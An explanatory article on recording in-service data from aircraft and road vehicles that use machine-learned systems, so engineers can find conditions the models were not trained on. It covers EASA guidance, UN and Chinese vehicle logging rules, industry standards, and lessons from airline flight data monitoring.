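# Recording data from aircraft and vehicles to find conditions their learned systems have not met

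## What is recorded from a learned system in service, and why?

Aircraft and road vehicles increasingly use software that engineers fitted to examples instead of programming rule by rule. Such software finds pedestrians in a camera image, keeps a car in its lane or locates a runway. It uses a learned model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets so that the outputs match the answers in the examples. No collection of examples covers every condition that a vehicle will meet. In-service recording saves what the sensors measured and what the model computed during operation, so that engineers can find the missing conditions and then retrain the model, change the design or restrict its use.

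### A landing that nobody reports

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a visual landing system from the company Daedalean as a worked example in its guidance paper on machine learning. The system is meant for light aircraft in daylight and clear weather, and its only external sensor is a camera on the nose. Neural networks, which are learned models built from layers of simple arithmetic units, find the runway in the image and compute its geometry. Conventional software uses the geometry to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway, and a display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct glide path. Each output comes with an estimate of its uncertainty.

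In an invented example, an aircraft with a system of this kind approaches an airfield where contractors have relaid the first 300 metres of a pale concrete runway in black asphalt. The training images contain no two-tone runway. About two kilometres out, the network places the near corners of the runway at the seam between asphalt and concrete, so the computed runway begins 300 metres too far on. On a three-degree glide path, that error makes the display show the aircraft about 16 metres too low when it is at the correct height. The stated uncertainty stays small because the seam is sharp and the four corners form a plausible runway. The pilot looks out of the window, flies to the real end of the runway and lands without damage or an alarm, and nobody files a report.

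A month later, an engineer at the manufacturer wants to know whether the system has met anything it handles badly. The aircraft's track alone shows an ordinary landing. The display log alone shows an aircraft 16 metres low for most of a minute, which could mean that the pilot flew low. Comparing the two shows a difference of 300 metres along the runway, far more than the normal error in satellite positioning. The engineer can tell from this that something failed, but needs the camera image to find out what.

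### Why the test score gave no warning

Developers usually divide their examples into three sets. They fit the model's parameters on a training set, use a validation set to choose between versions, and keep a test set aside to measure the finished model. According to EASA, Daedalean's developers considered runways as well as landings when they split their data, so that the test set would include some runways that were not in the training set.

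*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers and researchers from aviation, rail and the car industry, explains why even a careful test has a limit. The measure that matters in service is the model's expected error over all the inputs it will receive. Nobody can compute that, so developers use the average error over the test examples instead. This average is a good approximation if the test examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the inputs in service. If they are not, there is no mathematical guarantee that the approximation is good.

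Some arithmetic makes the point. The overall error rate is a weighted sum:

overall error = sum over all conditions of (share of the condition × error rate in that condition)

Suppose the landing aid fails on 0.1% of images of ordinary runways and on half of all images of two-tone runways. If one test image in 10,000 shows a two-tone runway, the overall error rate in the test is about 0.105%. If resurfacing one summer raises the share of two-tone runways to 2% of images in service, the overall error rate rises to about 1.1%. The model and its error rate on each kind of runway are unchanged, so the tenfold rise comes entirely from distribution shift, a difference between how often conditions occur in service and in the development data. If the test set contains no two-tone runways, the developers have no estimate of the 50% failure rate and so cannot calculate the overall error rate in service.

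A bigger test is not an easy solution either. Delseny and colleagues apply a classic theorem that limits how far a model's error on new data can exceed its error on the data it learned from. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one in 100,000 for a deep network of moderate size would take around 10<sup>15</sup> examples, and the guarantee would hold only if the distribution of the data stayed the same. They also cite an experiment in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two standard image collections, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The accuracy of leading models fell by 3 to 15% on one collection and by 11 to 14% on the other. Since accuracy can fall this much between test sets designed to be similar, test results may not be a reliable guide to accuracy at a working airfield.

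Engineers try to limit the problem by defining an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions, such as weather, place, speed and light, for which they design a system and seek approval. For the landing aid, the parameters include altitude, distance to the runway, time of day, weather, and the brightness and contrast of the image. The approach to the resurfaced runway is within range on all of them, but the list does not include the uniformity of the surface, so a monitor that checked only the listed parameters would have classified the flight as normal.

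*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* gives a similar case from take-off. The stated ODD of its illustrative model stops at Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft can exceed that speed during take-off. If the requirements don't mention cargo aircraft, the gap is discovered only in operation. The paper and EASA use "novelty" only for data that lie inside the stated ODD but would have fallen outside it if the description had included one more parameter. The two-tone runway fits that definition. The wider term *novel condition* covers anything met in service that was absent or rare in the training and test data, whether inside or outside the stated ODD.

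Novel conditions have several origins. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, an early survey of ways to gather evidence that learned models are safe, list four reasons why inputs in service come to differ from those in development:

- The development data were unrepresentative from the start, or operators began to use the system more widely than its makers intended.
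- A component that feeds the model fails. A cracked lens belongs here, whereas a fly on the lens counts as part of the environment.
- An adversary manipulates the inputs.
- The world changes, sometimes because people adjust their behaviour to the model.

They add that most methods for detecting such a shift need many inputs from operation, which is a reason to collect them. Delseny and colleagues conclude that developers cannot guarantee in advance that a sample of images is representative, but can detect some cases where it is not by comparing new inputs with the training data.

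### Three reasons to keep a record

Early papers discussed recording mainly as a way to investigate accidents. Ashmore and colleagues wanted enough information to explain a model's behaviour after a crash or an incident, including at least the inputs, recorded continually and protected against alteration. They left open which information to keep, at what frequency and for how long. Two years later, Delseny and colleagues still listed accident investigation as an unsolved challenge, along with the question of how to translate performance on a data set into performance in operation. Accident data alone cannot answer that second question, which also requires records of ordinary flights and drives.

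EASA separates the purposes by who uses the data. Official investigators need to reconstruct the events that led to an accident or serious incident, so large aeroplanes and large helicopters must carry crash-protected recorders. Operators want to know whether their daily operations are safe. Many airlines already run flight data monitoring (FDM), a routine analysis of data from ordinary flights, and could add a learned system's outputs to it to see how crews use the system. The manufacturer needs development logging to check that the model still performs as it did in development, for instance by looking for drift between the inputs in service and the assumptions behind the ODD. One device may serve more than one of these purposes, but only the investigators' data have to survive a crash.

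A crash recorder would not have helped the engineer in the example. The type fitted to road cars saves a few seconds of signals such as speed and braking around an impact, and there was no impact. An aircraft's flight data recorder runs throughout the flight, but it eventually overwrites its data, and investigators have no reason to read it after a normal landing. It also typically stores quantities such as height, speed and control positions, but not the images that a camera-based model used.

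FDM comes closer, because its analysts also look at uneventful flights. If the operator logged the landing aid's output, a monthly analysis might well find the 300-metre disagreement, but the analyst still could not tell whether a two-tone runway or a dirty lens had caused it. A more basic obstacle is that FDM is compulsory only for some categories of large aeroplane. Daedalean's system is meant for light aircraft, which may have neither a monitoring programme nor a crash recorder. For those aircraft, the manufacturer's own log may be the only record.

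### What a useful record holds

| Item | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Sensor input, raw or compressed | Shows the condition itself, and lets engineers run the model on it again |
| Model output | Shows the error, here the corners at the seam and the resulting position |
| Confidence or uncertainty | Separates errors that the system could have flagged from those it could not |
| Model version | Identifies the software to rerun, since an update may have changed the behaviour |
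| Synchronised time | Matches each image to the right position and the right pilot action |
| Place | Gives an independent position to compare with the output, and groups events at one site |
| System state | Rules a failed sensor, a wrong setting or an inactive function in or out |
| What the human did | Shows whether the pilot or driver followed the output, overrode it or ignored it |

Synchronisation matters because a light aircraft on approach covers about 35 metres a second. If the camera's clock and the satellite receiver's clock differ by half a second, the comparison between their data will be off by about 18 metres even if the model makes no mistake.

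Choosing how much of the input to store is harder. The landing aid's network works on a small image, 512 by 512 pixels, and storing only that saves space. But if the fault lies in the earlier step that crops the runway from the full picture, the stored image may not contain the runway. Compressing images also saves space, but it may alter the model's output. Delseny and colleagues describe image changes, invisible to a person, that make a network give a wrong answer. Those changes are deliberately constructed, unlike ordinary compression, but an engineer who reruns a model on compressed images should still check that it gives the original output. This check is one reason to store the output, even when it seems possible to recompute it from the input.

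A single image may not be enough to reproduce the landing aid's output, because the aid filters its position estimate over time and each result depends partly on earlier frames. Ashmore and colleagues ask for the record to include a model's internal state whenever that state changes during operation, and the same reasoning applies to the filter that follows the network. The alternative is to keep enough earlier frames to reconstruct the filter's state.

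A network can produce confidence figures that look like probabilities, but Delseny and colleagues warn that such a figure is usually not the chance that the answer is right, unless the developers have calibrated it against separate data. In the example, the small uncertainty was wrong. Confidence is still worth storing because, over thousands of landings, engineers can count how often the true position fell within the stated margin. A margin that is too narrow at one airfield but sound everywhere else is a strong clue that the airfield has conditions the network has not met.

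The human's actions are ambiguous too. The pilot in the example flew to the real end of the runway. He or she may have noticed the error and rejected the guidance, or may never have looked at the display.

### From the ring buffer to the training set

Full sensor data are bulky, and most of them show nothing new. Recording systems therefore commonly log compact items, such as outputs and positions, for the whole journey and save images only around selected moments. But the on-board computer can recognise such a moment only once it has begun, and the most informative seconds may already have passed.

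A ring buffer deals with this. It is a fixed-size memory that continually overwrites its oldest data, so it always holds, say, the last 30 seconds. At ten uncompressed images a second, of the size the landing aid's network uses, that takes up about 240 megabytes. A recording trigger, an on-board rule or model that selects data to save or send, runs alongside the buffer. For the landing aid, EASA suggests comparing its output with satellite positioning or the airport's radio landing guidance, where available, and looking for differences that the precision of those systems cannot explain. In the example, a trigger based on this comparison might wait three seconds, in case the satellite position is briefly wrong, then copy the buffer to permanent storage and keep recording for another ten. The saved clip would include the frames in which the estimated corners settled on the seam. A trigger that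 responded only to high uncertainty would have saved nothing, and the buffer would have overwritten those frames about half a minute later.

After the flight, the aircraft uploads the clip with a checksum that exposes any later alteration. The engineer sorts the month's clips by size of disagreement and finds five from the same airfield. Rerunning the recorded version of the model on the images gives the same corners, which makes a temporary hardware fault unlikely. Before concluding that the model is at fault, the engineer must check whether the airfield had moved the official start of the landing area to the seam, as airfields sometimes do during construction work. If it had, the model would have been right and the runway database out of date.

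People then label the images. For Daedalean's system, they mark the four corners of the runway in every picture, and the labels then go through manual review, statistical checks and comparison with other data sources. A new condition can require a decision that the labelling instructions did not cover, in this case that the black section counts as runway.

The labelled clips can go into the next training set or a test set, but using the same clips for both would make the test unfair. The manufacturer can also add surface uniformity to the ODD and exclude two-tone runways until the model handles them. Ashmore and colleagues point out that data from operational use are relevant by definition but unlikely to supply everything a developer needs. Five clips of one runway, probably taken in similar light, are weak evidence about the next resurfaced runway, where the seam may be in a different place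 or the asphalt a different colour.

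## What do aviation and road rules ask to be recorded?

The manufacturer of the landing aid could study the two-tone runway only because an aircraft had saved pictures of it. No European aviation rule specifically for learned systems is in force yet, so the manufacturer decides whether to save such pictures. EASA has published detailed proposals on what such a manufacturer should record. UN and Chinese rules already require cars with automated driving to record some data, but most of it concerns who was in control and what happened around a collision.

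### Watching a design after approval

The EU airworthiness rules known as Part 21 already require a company that holds the approval for an aircraft design to collect and analyse data on problems in service, and to report and investigate potentially unsafe conditions. If the design proves unsafe, EASA issues an airworthiness directive, which orders a corrective action by a set date. The process usually starts when somebody notices a problem. Nobody reported the landing on the resurfaced runway, so the manufacturer would have received nothing to analyse.

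In Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024, EASA proposes additions to this process for learned systems. The paper sets objectives for the "applicant", the company seeking approval, and suggests ways to meet them. Under objective SA-02, the applicant should identify which data it needs to record to keep assessing the system's safety in service. The data should reveal events and slow declines in performance that could reduce safety margins. They should also show whether the design assumptions still hold, especially those about the ODD. EASA gives distribution shift as an example of what to check.

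Checking for a shift in the conditions the landing aid meets would require logging at least some data, such as airfield, time of day and image contrast, on ordinary approaches as well as bad ones, because nobody can calculate a change in proportions from the failures alone.

Under Objective SA-03, the applicant should choose metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance. For aircraft, EASA suggests adapting the procedure for "candidate certification maintenance requirements", which designers use to schedule periodic checks for faults with no outward sign. The applicant's choices matter a great deal. Suppose the manufacturer allows two large position errors per 1,000 approaches and reviews the whole fleet each month. Five errors in 4,000 approaches come to 1.25 per 1,000, so the fleet passes. But if all five happened among the 20 approaches to the resurfaced runway,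 the error rate there is 25%, which the manufacturer would see only if it also broke the figures down by airfield.

### What the on-board monitors would have logged

EASA also wants the system to check, while it runs, that its inputs lie within the ODD (objective EXP-05), that its outputs stay within set performance limits (EXP-06) and that its confidence is high enough for operational use (EXP-07). Under EXP-08, the applicant adds the results of these checks to the list of data to record.

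On the approach to the two-tone runway, all three checks could easily have come out normal, because the listed parameters were in range and the stated uncertainty was small. A log of only the monitoring results would then have shown nothing unusual.

EXP-05 goes further than a range check because it also covers the distribution of the inputs. One image cannot show that a distribution has changed, but several hundred might show that images with a sharp line across the runway have become more common, if someone thought to measure this. EASA acknowledges that monitoring the boundaries can be fairly simple for inputs such as tables of numbers but much more complicated for images, for which it suggests a separate detector to check whether an input resembles the development data.

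The output check is more promising because the applicant chooses the performance limits. If those limits include a maximum disagreement with satellite positioning, the 300-metre error exceeds it at once. So EXP-06 catches the novel condition only if the applicant's limits include a comparison with an independent reference.

### The five ways to meet the recording objective

The central objective, EXP-09, is that the applicant should provide the means to record and later retrieve the operational data needed to explain how the system behaved and interacted with its user. EASA lists five "anticipated means of compliance", which it expects to accept as ways of meeting the objective.

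| Means of compliance | What EASA expects | What it would mean for the landing aid |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-09-1 | Recording starts automatically before or when the system begins to operate and continues for as long as it operates | The log covers the whole approach, and the pilot need not switch it on |
| EXP-09-2 | Data sufficient to detect deviations from expected behaviour, establish their nature, time and size, reconstruct the inputs and outputs, and follow trends | The aircraft saves camera images and computed positions around each deviation, along with a reference position |
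| EXP-09-3 | Timely and complete access for those entitled to it, with conversion tools and the possibility of automatic processing | The manufacturer can gather clips from many aircraft over months and sort them |
| EXP-09-4 | Data sufficient to reconstruct the system's operation and its interaction with the user before an accident or incident | Investigators can see the images, the guidance and, where necessary, what the pilot did or said |
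| EXP-09-5 | Data that investigators can retrieve after an accident, from a crashworthy memory if the system is airborne | The aircraft carries a protected memory and a means of locating it |

The last two apply only to official accident and incident investigation, the one purpose for which EASA expects a crash-protected recorder. This limit matters for light aircraft because crash protection adds weight and cost. The recorder need not be part of the learned system, and EASA considers it often preferable to send the data to a dedicated device. Airlines could use the same data in flight data monitoring, but EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) reports several problems with implementing such monitoring.

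EXP-09-2 is the clause whose recordings could reveal the two-tone runway. Under it, the system should record the sequence of inputs and outputs during a deviation and, as far as possible, before it. The landing aid's inputs are camera images, and a ring buffer can keep those from the seconds before the deviation. An applicant might still argue for compressed images or a lower frame rate, since EASA sets no format or resolution.

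The word "deviation" weakens the requirement, because the aircraft has to keep detailed inputs only when something recognises that the system has departed from expected behaviour. Without the comparison with satellite positioning, an aircraft could satisfy the wording as its manufacturer understood it and still discard the informative frames. EASA does not ask for a random sample of images from ordinary approaches, although such a sample would give engineers some chance of finding errors that no monitor recognised. The distribution checks in SA-02 require some data from normal flights, but an applicant could meet them with summary figures.

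Issue 02 is not binding. EASA describes it as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance, but can apply parts of it to a particular project through a certification review item, a document that records how EASA and the applicant will settle an open question. Issue 02 initially excludes learned components at the two most demanding development assurance levels for airborne systems, partly because operating experience with the guidance is limited. EASA intends to revisit this limit as experience grows, and the proposed recordings are one way for applicants to provide that experience.

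### From guidance to proposed rules

EASA has since moved towards formal rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which EASA says contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It is directly linked to the recording objectives because EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking task make Issue 02 its basis.

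*EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (AIN, 2025) reported a three-month consultation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses in September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Applicants therefore cannot yet treat the wording on records as settled.

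120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website about drone rules, links the proposal's documentation duties to Article 12 of the AI Act, on record-keeping. That article requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically, partly to help identify risks and support monitoring after sale. An event log can meet this requirement without including camera images, so if the final aviation rules went no further than Article 12, they would require less than EXP-09-2 does.

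120magl also lists systems that the proposal leaves out, including those whose failure could be catastrophic and those that keep learning during operation. Because the second group is excluded, an aircraft's recording of the two-tone runway would change the model's behaviour only after the manufacturer had trained and approved a new version.

On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge. It also covers advanced automation, where EASA (2026) expects the human user to be remote or absent. None of the additions listed in EASA's announcement concerns recording. But if advanced automation left no pilot on board, engineers could no longer use recordings to compare the system's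 guidance with what a pilot chose to do, and would need an independent sensor or later human review as the reference.

A company could also collect experience by running a system in *shadow mode*, where the model receives live inputs but controls nothing, and engineers compare its outputs with what the pilot or driver did. The landing aid, for example, could compute guidance on every approach without displaying it. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned commentary on the paper's opening chapters, reports that Issue 03 allows for service experience from "shadow operations". The commentary gives no conditions for such trials and does not explain how much they would count towards approval. It is weak evidence of what EASA will accept, and Issue 03 was published as a proposal.

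EASA is firmer about the general need for monitoring in its advice to other regulators. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking how a company will detect data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. It recommends that authorities ask applicants to describe this monitoring before discussing a detailed route to approval with them.

Industry is preparing its own standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. In March 2024, EASA described the work of their joint group as still under way. Waller's presentation *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, given while the 2025 proposal was open for comment, lists the group among the bodies that EASA works with. Publication alone would not make the standard compulsory, but regulators can recognise an industry standard as an acceptable way to meet a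 rule, which gives aviation companies a strong reason to follow it.

### What cars have to log

Road rules go further than aviation rules in making a recorder compulsory, but the recorder serves a narrower purpose. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which control a car on motorway-type roads while the driver remains available to take over. Manufacturers must comply with it to gain approval under it in countries that apply the regulation, including those of the EU. Each car must have a data storage system for automated driving that logs a fixed list of events, including the lane-keeping system being switched on or off, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision and a severe failure.

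Each entry in the log records the type of event, the reason for it where relevant, the date, and the time to the second. The manufacturer must also make the software version identifiable. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest, so how long an entry lasts depends on the memory's capacity and how often the car generates events. The log contains no camera images. A separate event data recorder covers the seconds around a crash.

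A car with such a system might be driving through motorway roadworks where contractors have ground off the old white lines and painted yellow ones. In low sun, the ground strips shine more brightly than the paint. The system begins to follow a strip, and the driver pulls the wheel back. The log will show that the driver overrode the system by steering at, say, 17:42:08. An investigator can use this to establish who was in control, but not what the system misidentified as a lane marking. If the system returns to following the yellow line before the driver reacts, the compulsory log may have no entry at all.

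Regulation 157's annex on auditing the manufacturer sets a wider duty. The manufacturer must have processes to monitor safety-relevant incidents caused by the system, deal with gaps that come to light after sale and report critical incidents to the approval authority. The annex does not specify which sensor data the manufacturer should keep for these purposes.

The UN has also been preparing a regulation for automated driving systems in general, with a vote planned for June 2026. A UN regulation enters into force at least six months after countries are formally notified of its adoption, so even a vote on schedule would not have made it binding by early December. In the UN guidelines behind it, in-service monitoring is one of the main ways to assess safety. One stated purpose of this monitoring is to find new scenarios and add them to a shared catalogue, which is much closer to a search for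 novel conditions than the event log in Regulation 157 is.

China's GB 44497, a mandatory national standard for automated-driving recorders, was published in 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Like Regulation 157, it requires timestamped entries for events such as activation and takeover requests. It also requires data from the period around a collision or a risk of one, including information about the car's surroundings. Those data could help engineers understand an unfamiliar obstacle that the car nearly hit, but they would help less with the ground-off lines, where the car drifted without coming close to anything.

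### Voluntary standards for learning from the road

Three industry standards give more weight to the search for unfamiliar conditions, though none is compulsory in itself. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazardous behaviour in systems that have no fault. It calls a circumstance that sets off such behaviour, such as low sun on ground-off road markings, a *triggering condition*, which is different from a recording trigger. Manufacturers who follow the standard set up a field-monitoring process before release and use it to look for hazards that their earlier analysis missed.

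ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, takes a similar approach to AI components in road vehicles and extends safety assurance into operation. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. UL 4600, a standard from the United States for the safety of autonomous products, calls for measurable indicators to support a developer's safety argument. A developer might claim that the car's estimated lane position stays within 30 centimetres of the true one, then check this continually against a detailed map. If the error exceeds 30 centimetres, the claim is wrong even if no crash follows. This approach resembles EASA's objective SA-03 and would probably have flagged the drift in the roadworks.

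| Text | Status in December 2026 | Sensor inputs a company has to keep |
|---|---|---|
| EU Part 21 | Binding | None specified for learned systems |
| EASA Issue 02 | Guidance, not binding | Inputs during deviations and, where possible, before them |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed | Not settled; the rulemaking builds on Issue 02 |
| EASA Issue 03 | Published as a proposal; guidance | Not settled |
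| UN Regulation 157 | Binding where countries apply it | None in the event log |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Not yet in force | Not settled; the underlying guidelines stress monitoring and reporting |
| China's GB 44497 | Binding in China | Information on surroundings around collisions and collision risks |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Industry standard, voluntary in itself | Not settled |
| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Voluntary | Largely the manufacturer's choice |

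Of these texts, EASA's non-binding guidance contains the most explicit request for data that could reveal a novel condition without a crash or near miss. The binding road rules specify their logs more precisely, but a company could meet Regulation 157's logging requirements without having an image of the road its car misinterpreted. The duty to monitor incidents may be more useful than the log for finding such conditions, because an authority auditing a manufacturer under Regulation 157 can ask how the company would learn about a drift that the driver corrected. A manufacturer that keeps only the compulsory log would struggle to answer.

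## What has flight data monitoring taught airlines about finding the unexpected?

For about fifty years, airlines have searched the recordings of uneventful flights for signs of danger. Oehling and Barry (2019), in *Using machine learning methods in airline flight data monitoring*, trace the practice to the 1970s, when Hawker Siddeley Trident airliners began to carry quick access recorders. Ground staff can copy data from these after an ordinary landing without touching the crash-protected recorder. The EU made flight data monitoring (FDM) compulsory in 2008 for commercial aeroplanes above 27,000 kg, which includes all Airbus and Boeing airliners, and in 2019 for offshore helicopters.

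At the airline that Oehling and Barry studied, aircraft record between 150 and 2,000 parameters on each flight, such as airspeed, height and heading, usually one to eight times a second. After landing, a technician collects the data or the aircraft sends them over a wireless link. Software on the ground converts them into ordinary units and looks for exceedances, which are moments when a parameter or combination of parameters passes a limit the airline set in advance. An airline may run more than a hundred such searches on every flight. It also keeps selected measurements from all flights, including those without an exceedance, so analysts know what normal flying looks like.

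### From a fast approach to a corrective action

Suppose an airline requires its crews to have the aircraft stable by 1,000 feet above the runway, with the landing gear down, the flaps in the landing position and the speed no more than 10 knots above the target. Now suppose an aircraft is 22 knots too fast at 1,000 feet, and its flaps don't reach the landing position until 700 feet.

The recording contains columns of numbers for speed, height and flap position, which the software uses to detect an unstable approach. It finds the stretch below 1,000 feet, compares the speed with the target and creates an event if the excess lasts more than five seconds. This airline grades an excess of 10 knots as low severity, 15 as medium and 20 as high, so the flight's event is graded high.

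An analyst then validates the event. In the offshore helicopter guidance in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Part-SPA* (2025), validation means deciding whether an event is genuine and abnormal, before considering its causes and risk. A faulty airspeed sensor could have produced the same numbers, but the engine thrust, ground speed and rate of descent all fit a fast approach, so the analyst confirms the event.

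The analyst then checks whether the flight is part of a pattern, and finds the same event on 3% of approaches to this runway and 0.8% elsewhere. A colleague who is allowed to know the crew's identity asks the pilots what happened, and they explain that air traffic control kept them high until late in the descent. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2024-02* (2024) lists such instructions among the known contributors to unstable approaches. The airline raises the matter with the controllers and warns its crews about the runway. Over the following months, analysts check that the rate falls and that the problem has not moved to another runway.

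### What EASA's inspectors found

The software caught the fast approach because somebody had written a search for it and chosen a sensible limit. Oehling and Barry point out that analysts notice and correct a limit that is too tight, because it gives them many false alarms. They can miss one that is too loose for years, because it produces no alarms and they rarely look at flights without events. A danger for which nobody has written a search can go unnoticed for the same reason.

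EASA's inspectors found such cases in airlines' programmes in 2019 and 2020. One operator had set its limits so wide that events were too rare to show a trend. Another had no searches for some phases of flight. A third used standard searches that did not match its own procedures, and a fourth could not say what share of its flights it was monitoring. These are only examples, and the inspection reports are not public, so it is hard to tell how common each fault was. EASA nevertheless concluded that many programmes were not effective enough, partly because small and medium-sized operators gave them too few staff.

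Accident investigators found similar gaps. After a serious incident involving an Airbus A340 at Bogotá in March 2017, the French investigation bureau recommended that European airlines monitor their take-off performance, or at least long take-offs. British investigators made a similar recommendation after an incident with a Boeing 737 at Kuusamo in Finland in December 2021. EASA cites investigations like these as evidence that an airline can miss a worsening trend if crews don't report it and the software isn't set to detect it.

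EASA's *Executive Director Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) is the response. It leaves the binding rule alone and changes the acceptable means of compliance, which are non-binding standards that airlines can follow to show that they meet the rule. The new text applies from 1 January 2028, so airlines are still working under the old one. EASA softened several of its targets after consultation:

| Step | Proposed in 2024 | Adopted in 2025 |
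|---|---|---|
| Collecting flights with valid data | 80% for each aircraft, or 60% if the cost would be disproportionate | 80% across the fleet, or 60% for operators with fewer than 20 aircraft |
| Noticing that an aircraft's data have stopped arriving | Within 15 days, or 22 if the cost would be disproportionate | Within 22 days or 10 flights, with a repair within 120 days |
| Processing the data | Within 15 days for 80% of collected flights, or 22 if the cost would be disproportionate | Within 22 days or 10 further flights, for 80% of collected flights |

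Measuring the collection rate across the whole fleet instead of for each aircraft matters for rare events. At a collection rate of 60%, each flight has a 40% chance of being missing from the data. If five flights meet an unusual condition and the gaps are random, the chance of losing all five is only about 1%. But if one aircraft with a broken recorder made all five flights, the airline loses them all, and the fleet average may still look acceptable. The new time limits for noticing and repairing a failure reduce this risk but don't remove it.

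EASA has also widened what airlines should look for, and now expects the core searches to pick up flying outside normal practice, even when it isn't serious enough for a mandatory report. There is also a minimum set of risks to monitor, which for offshore helicopters consists of loss of control, collision with terrain, collision with obstacles and leaving the landing area. An airline that follows the new text should miss fewer known dangers, but it will still be searching for dangers that are already on a list.

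### A search without preset limits

Oehling and Barry tried to find dangerous flights without specifying in advance what would be wrong with them. An airline with about 300 aircraft supplied recordings from March 2013 to March 2016, covering landings on 895 runways. The paper reports a data set of 1.2 million flights, of which 1,097,943 remained in the final analysis.

They concentrated on the last ten nautical miles before landing and took six values at each mile: distance from the runway's extended centreline, height above the runway, airspeed, the angle between the aircraft's track and the runway, the angle of the flight path, and acceleration. Each approach became a list of 60 numbers. Because they measured position relative to the runway, they could compare approaches to any two airports. They also rescaled each number by its average and spread so that heights in thousands of feet would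 not outweigh accelerations in fractions of a g.

Their outlier method, Local Outlier Probability, treats each flight as a point in a space with 60 dimensions. It compares how isolated the flight is with how isolated its nearest neighbours are. In simplified form:

relative isolation = distance from the flight to its neighbours ÷ average distance from those neighbours to their own neighbours

A ratio of about 1 means that the flight is as close to its neighbors as they are to their own. A ratio of 4 means that it is far from the nearest group. The method converts the ratio into a score between 0 and 1. Because each flight is compared only with those near it, a large aircraft that lands faster than most is not an outlier if other large aircraft land at similar speeds.

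The calculation took 100 hours on one processor. Oehling and Barry then sent the airline's review pilots all 134 flights that scored at least 0.99, a cut-off they call somewhat arbitrary. This was about one flight in 8,200. The reviewers, who averaged more than ten years of FDM experience, rated 22 of the flights as relevant to safety. The existing system had missed 17 of those 22.

Two of the new cases were unstable approaches by Airbus A320s. Both aircraft extended their flaps and landing gear late, and one also flew below the glide path, setting off five separate events. The software graded all these events as medium severity, and the airline reviewed only high-severity events, so no pilot had looked at either flight. The outlier method combined the deviations into one score. When the reviewers saw the two flights, they gave them the second-highest severity rating of any approach.

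The search also found manoeuvres that nobody had thought to define. Three aircraft had flown a full circle on final approach, one of them very low, and three others had swerved off the approach path and back, apparently to avoid something. Of the three circles, the reviewers judged only the lowest relevant to safety, but neither the airline's FDM department nor its software supplier had considered that an airliner might do this so close to landing.

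The remaining 112 flights were false alarms. The method's precision was therefore 0.16, compared with 0.23 for the existing system, which had produced 1,982 relevant events and 6,654 false alarms. In 27 of the 112 cases, the recorder had briefly logged the aircraft's track as zero, which made it appear to be flying at a large angle to the runway. A simple filter would remove these and raise the precision to 0.21. Other flights were odd but harmless, for example because of unusual weather or an instruction from air traffic control. In the existing system, 6,171 of the 6,654 false alarms were technical, caused by data errors, unwanted triggering and similar problems.

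Precision can be low even when false alarms are very rare. The outlier method wrongly flagged only about 0.01% of ordinary flights, but there were so many ordinary flights that false alarms outnumbered real finds by five to one.

Recall, the share of all dangerous flights that the method caught, is unknown. To measure it, pilots would have to review tens or even hundreds of thousands of flights, nearly all of them uneventful. Oehling and Barry suggest that even on very pessimistic assumptions, only about one flight in a thousand has a relevant occurrence. At that rate the data would contain about 1,100 such flights, and the 22 the method found would be 2% of them. A lower cut-off would catch more, but about 1% of all flights scored 0.8 or higher, which is some 11,000 flights to review.

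The experiment is good evidence that even a mature list of searches misses some things, and that an outlier method practical for an airline can find some of them. It covered only one airline and one phase of flight, though, and it still depended on human foresight. Oehling and Barry chose their six quantities because accident statistics pointed to errors of position and energy, so a danger that affects neither will not show up. The outlier method will also miss a danger that becomes common. If dozens of crews fly the same bad approach to the same runway, those flights become one another's neighbours and no longer look isolated. Preset limits and trend statistics are better at catching that, which supports Oehling and Barry's view that the two methods should run side by side.

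EASA's 2025 guidance still deals mainly with preset events and measurements from all flights, but it recommends software that can connect to more advanced analysis tools. It also describes programmes in which many operators pool their recordings, which could help a small airline with too few flights to show a reliable trend.

### What airlines promise their pilots

An airline that analyses every flight could use the results to discipline its pilots. The binding European rule requires the programme to be non-punitive and to protect the source of the data, according to the version published by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), *ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*.

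Management and flight crew representatives sign a written procedure that sets out how the airline keeps crews' identities confidential. EASA describes a gatekeeper who alone may connect a name with an event. This is typically someone from the pilots' association or another person both sides trust. In the fast approach example, the gatekeeper would speak to the pilots and pass on their explanation without their names. If the airline later uses the flight in training, it first removes anything that could identify the pilots.

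EASA also tries to prevent subtler misuse of the data. If an airline gives pilots reports on their own flying, EASA prefers that the reports compare a flight with the airline's procedures rather than with colleagues' performance. It recommends a separate written procedure for other uses of the data, such as saving fuel. A report that the airline requests from a crew after an event has the same legal protection as one the crew volunteers.

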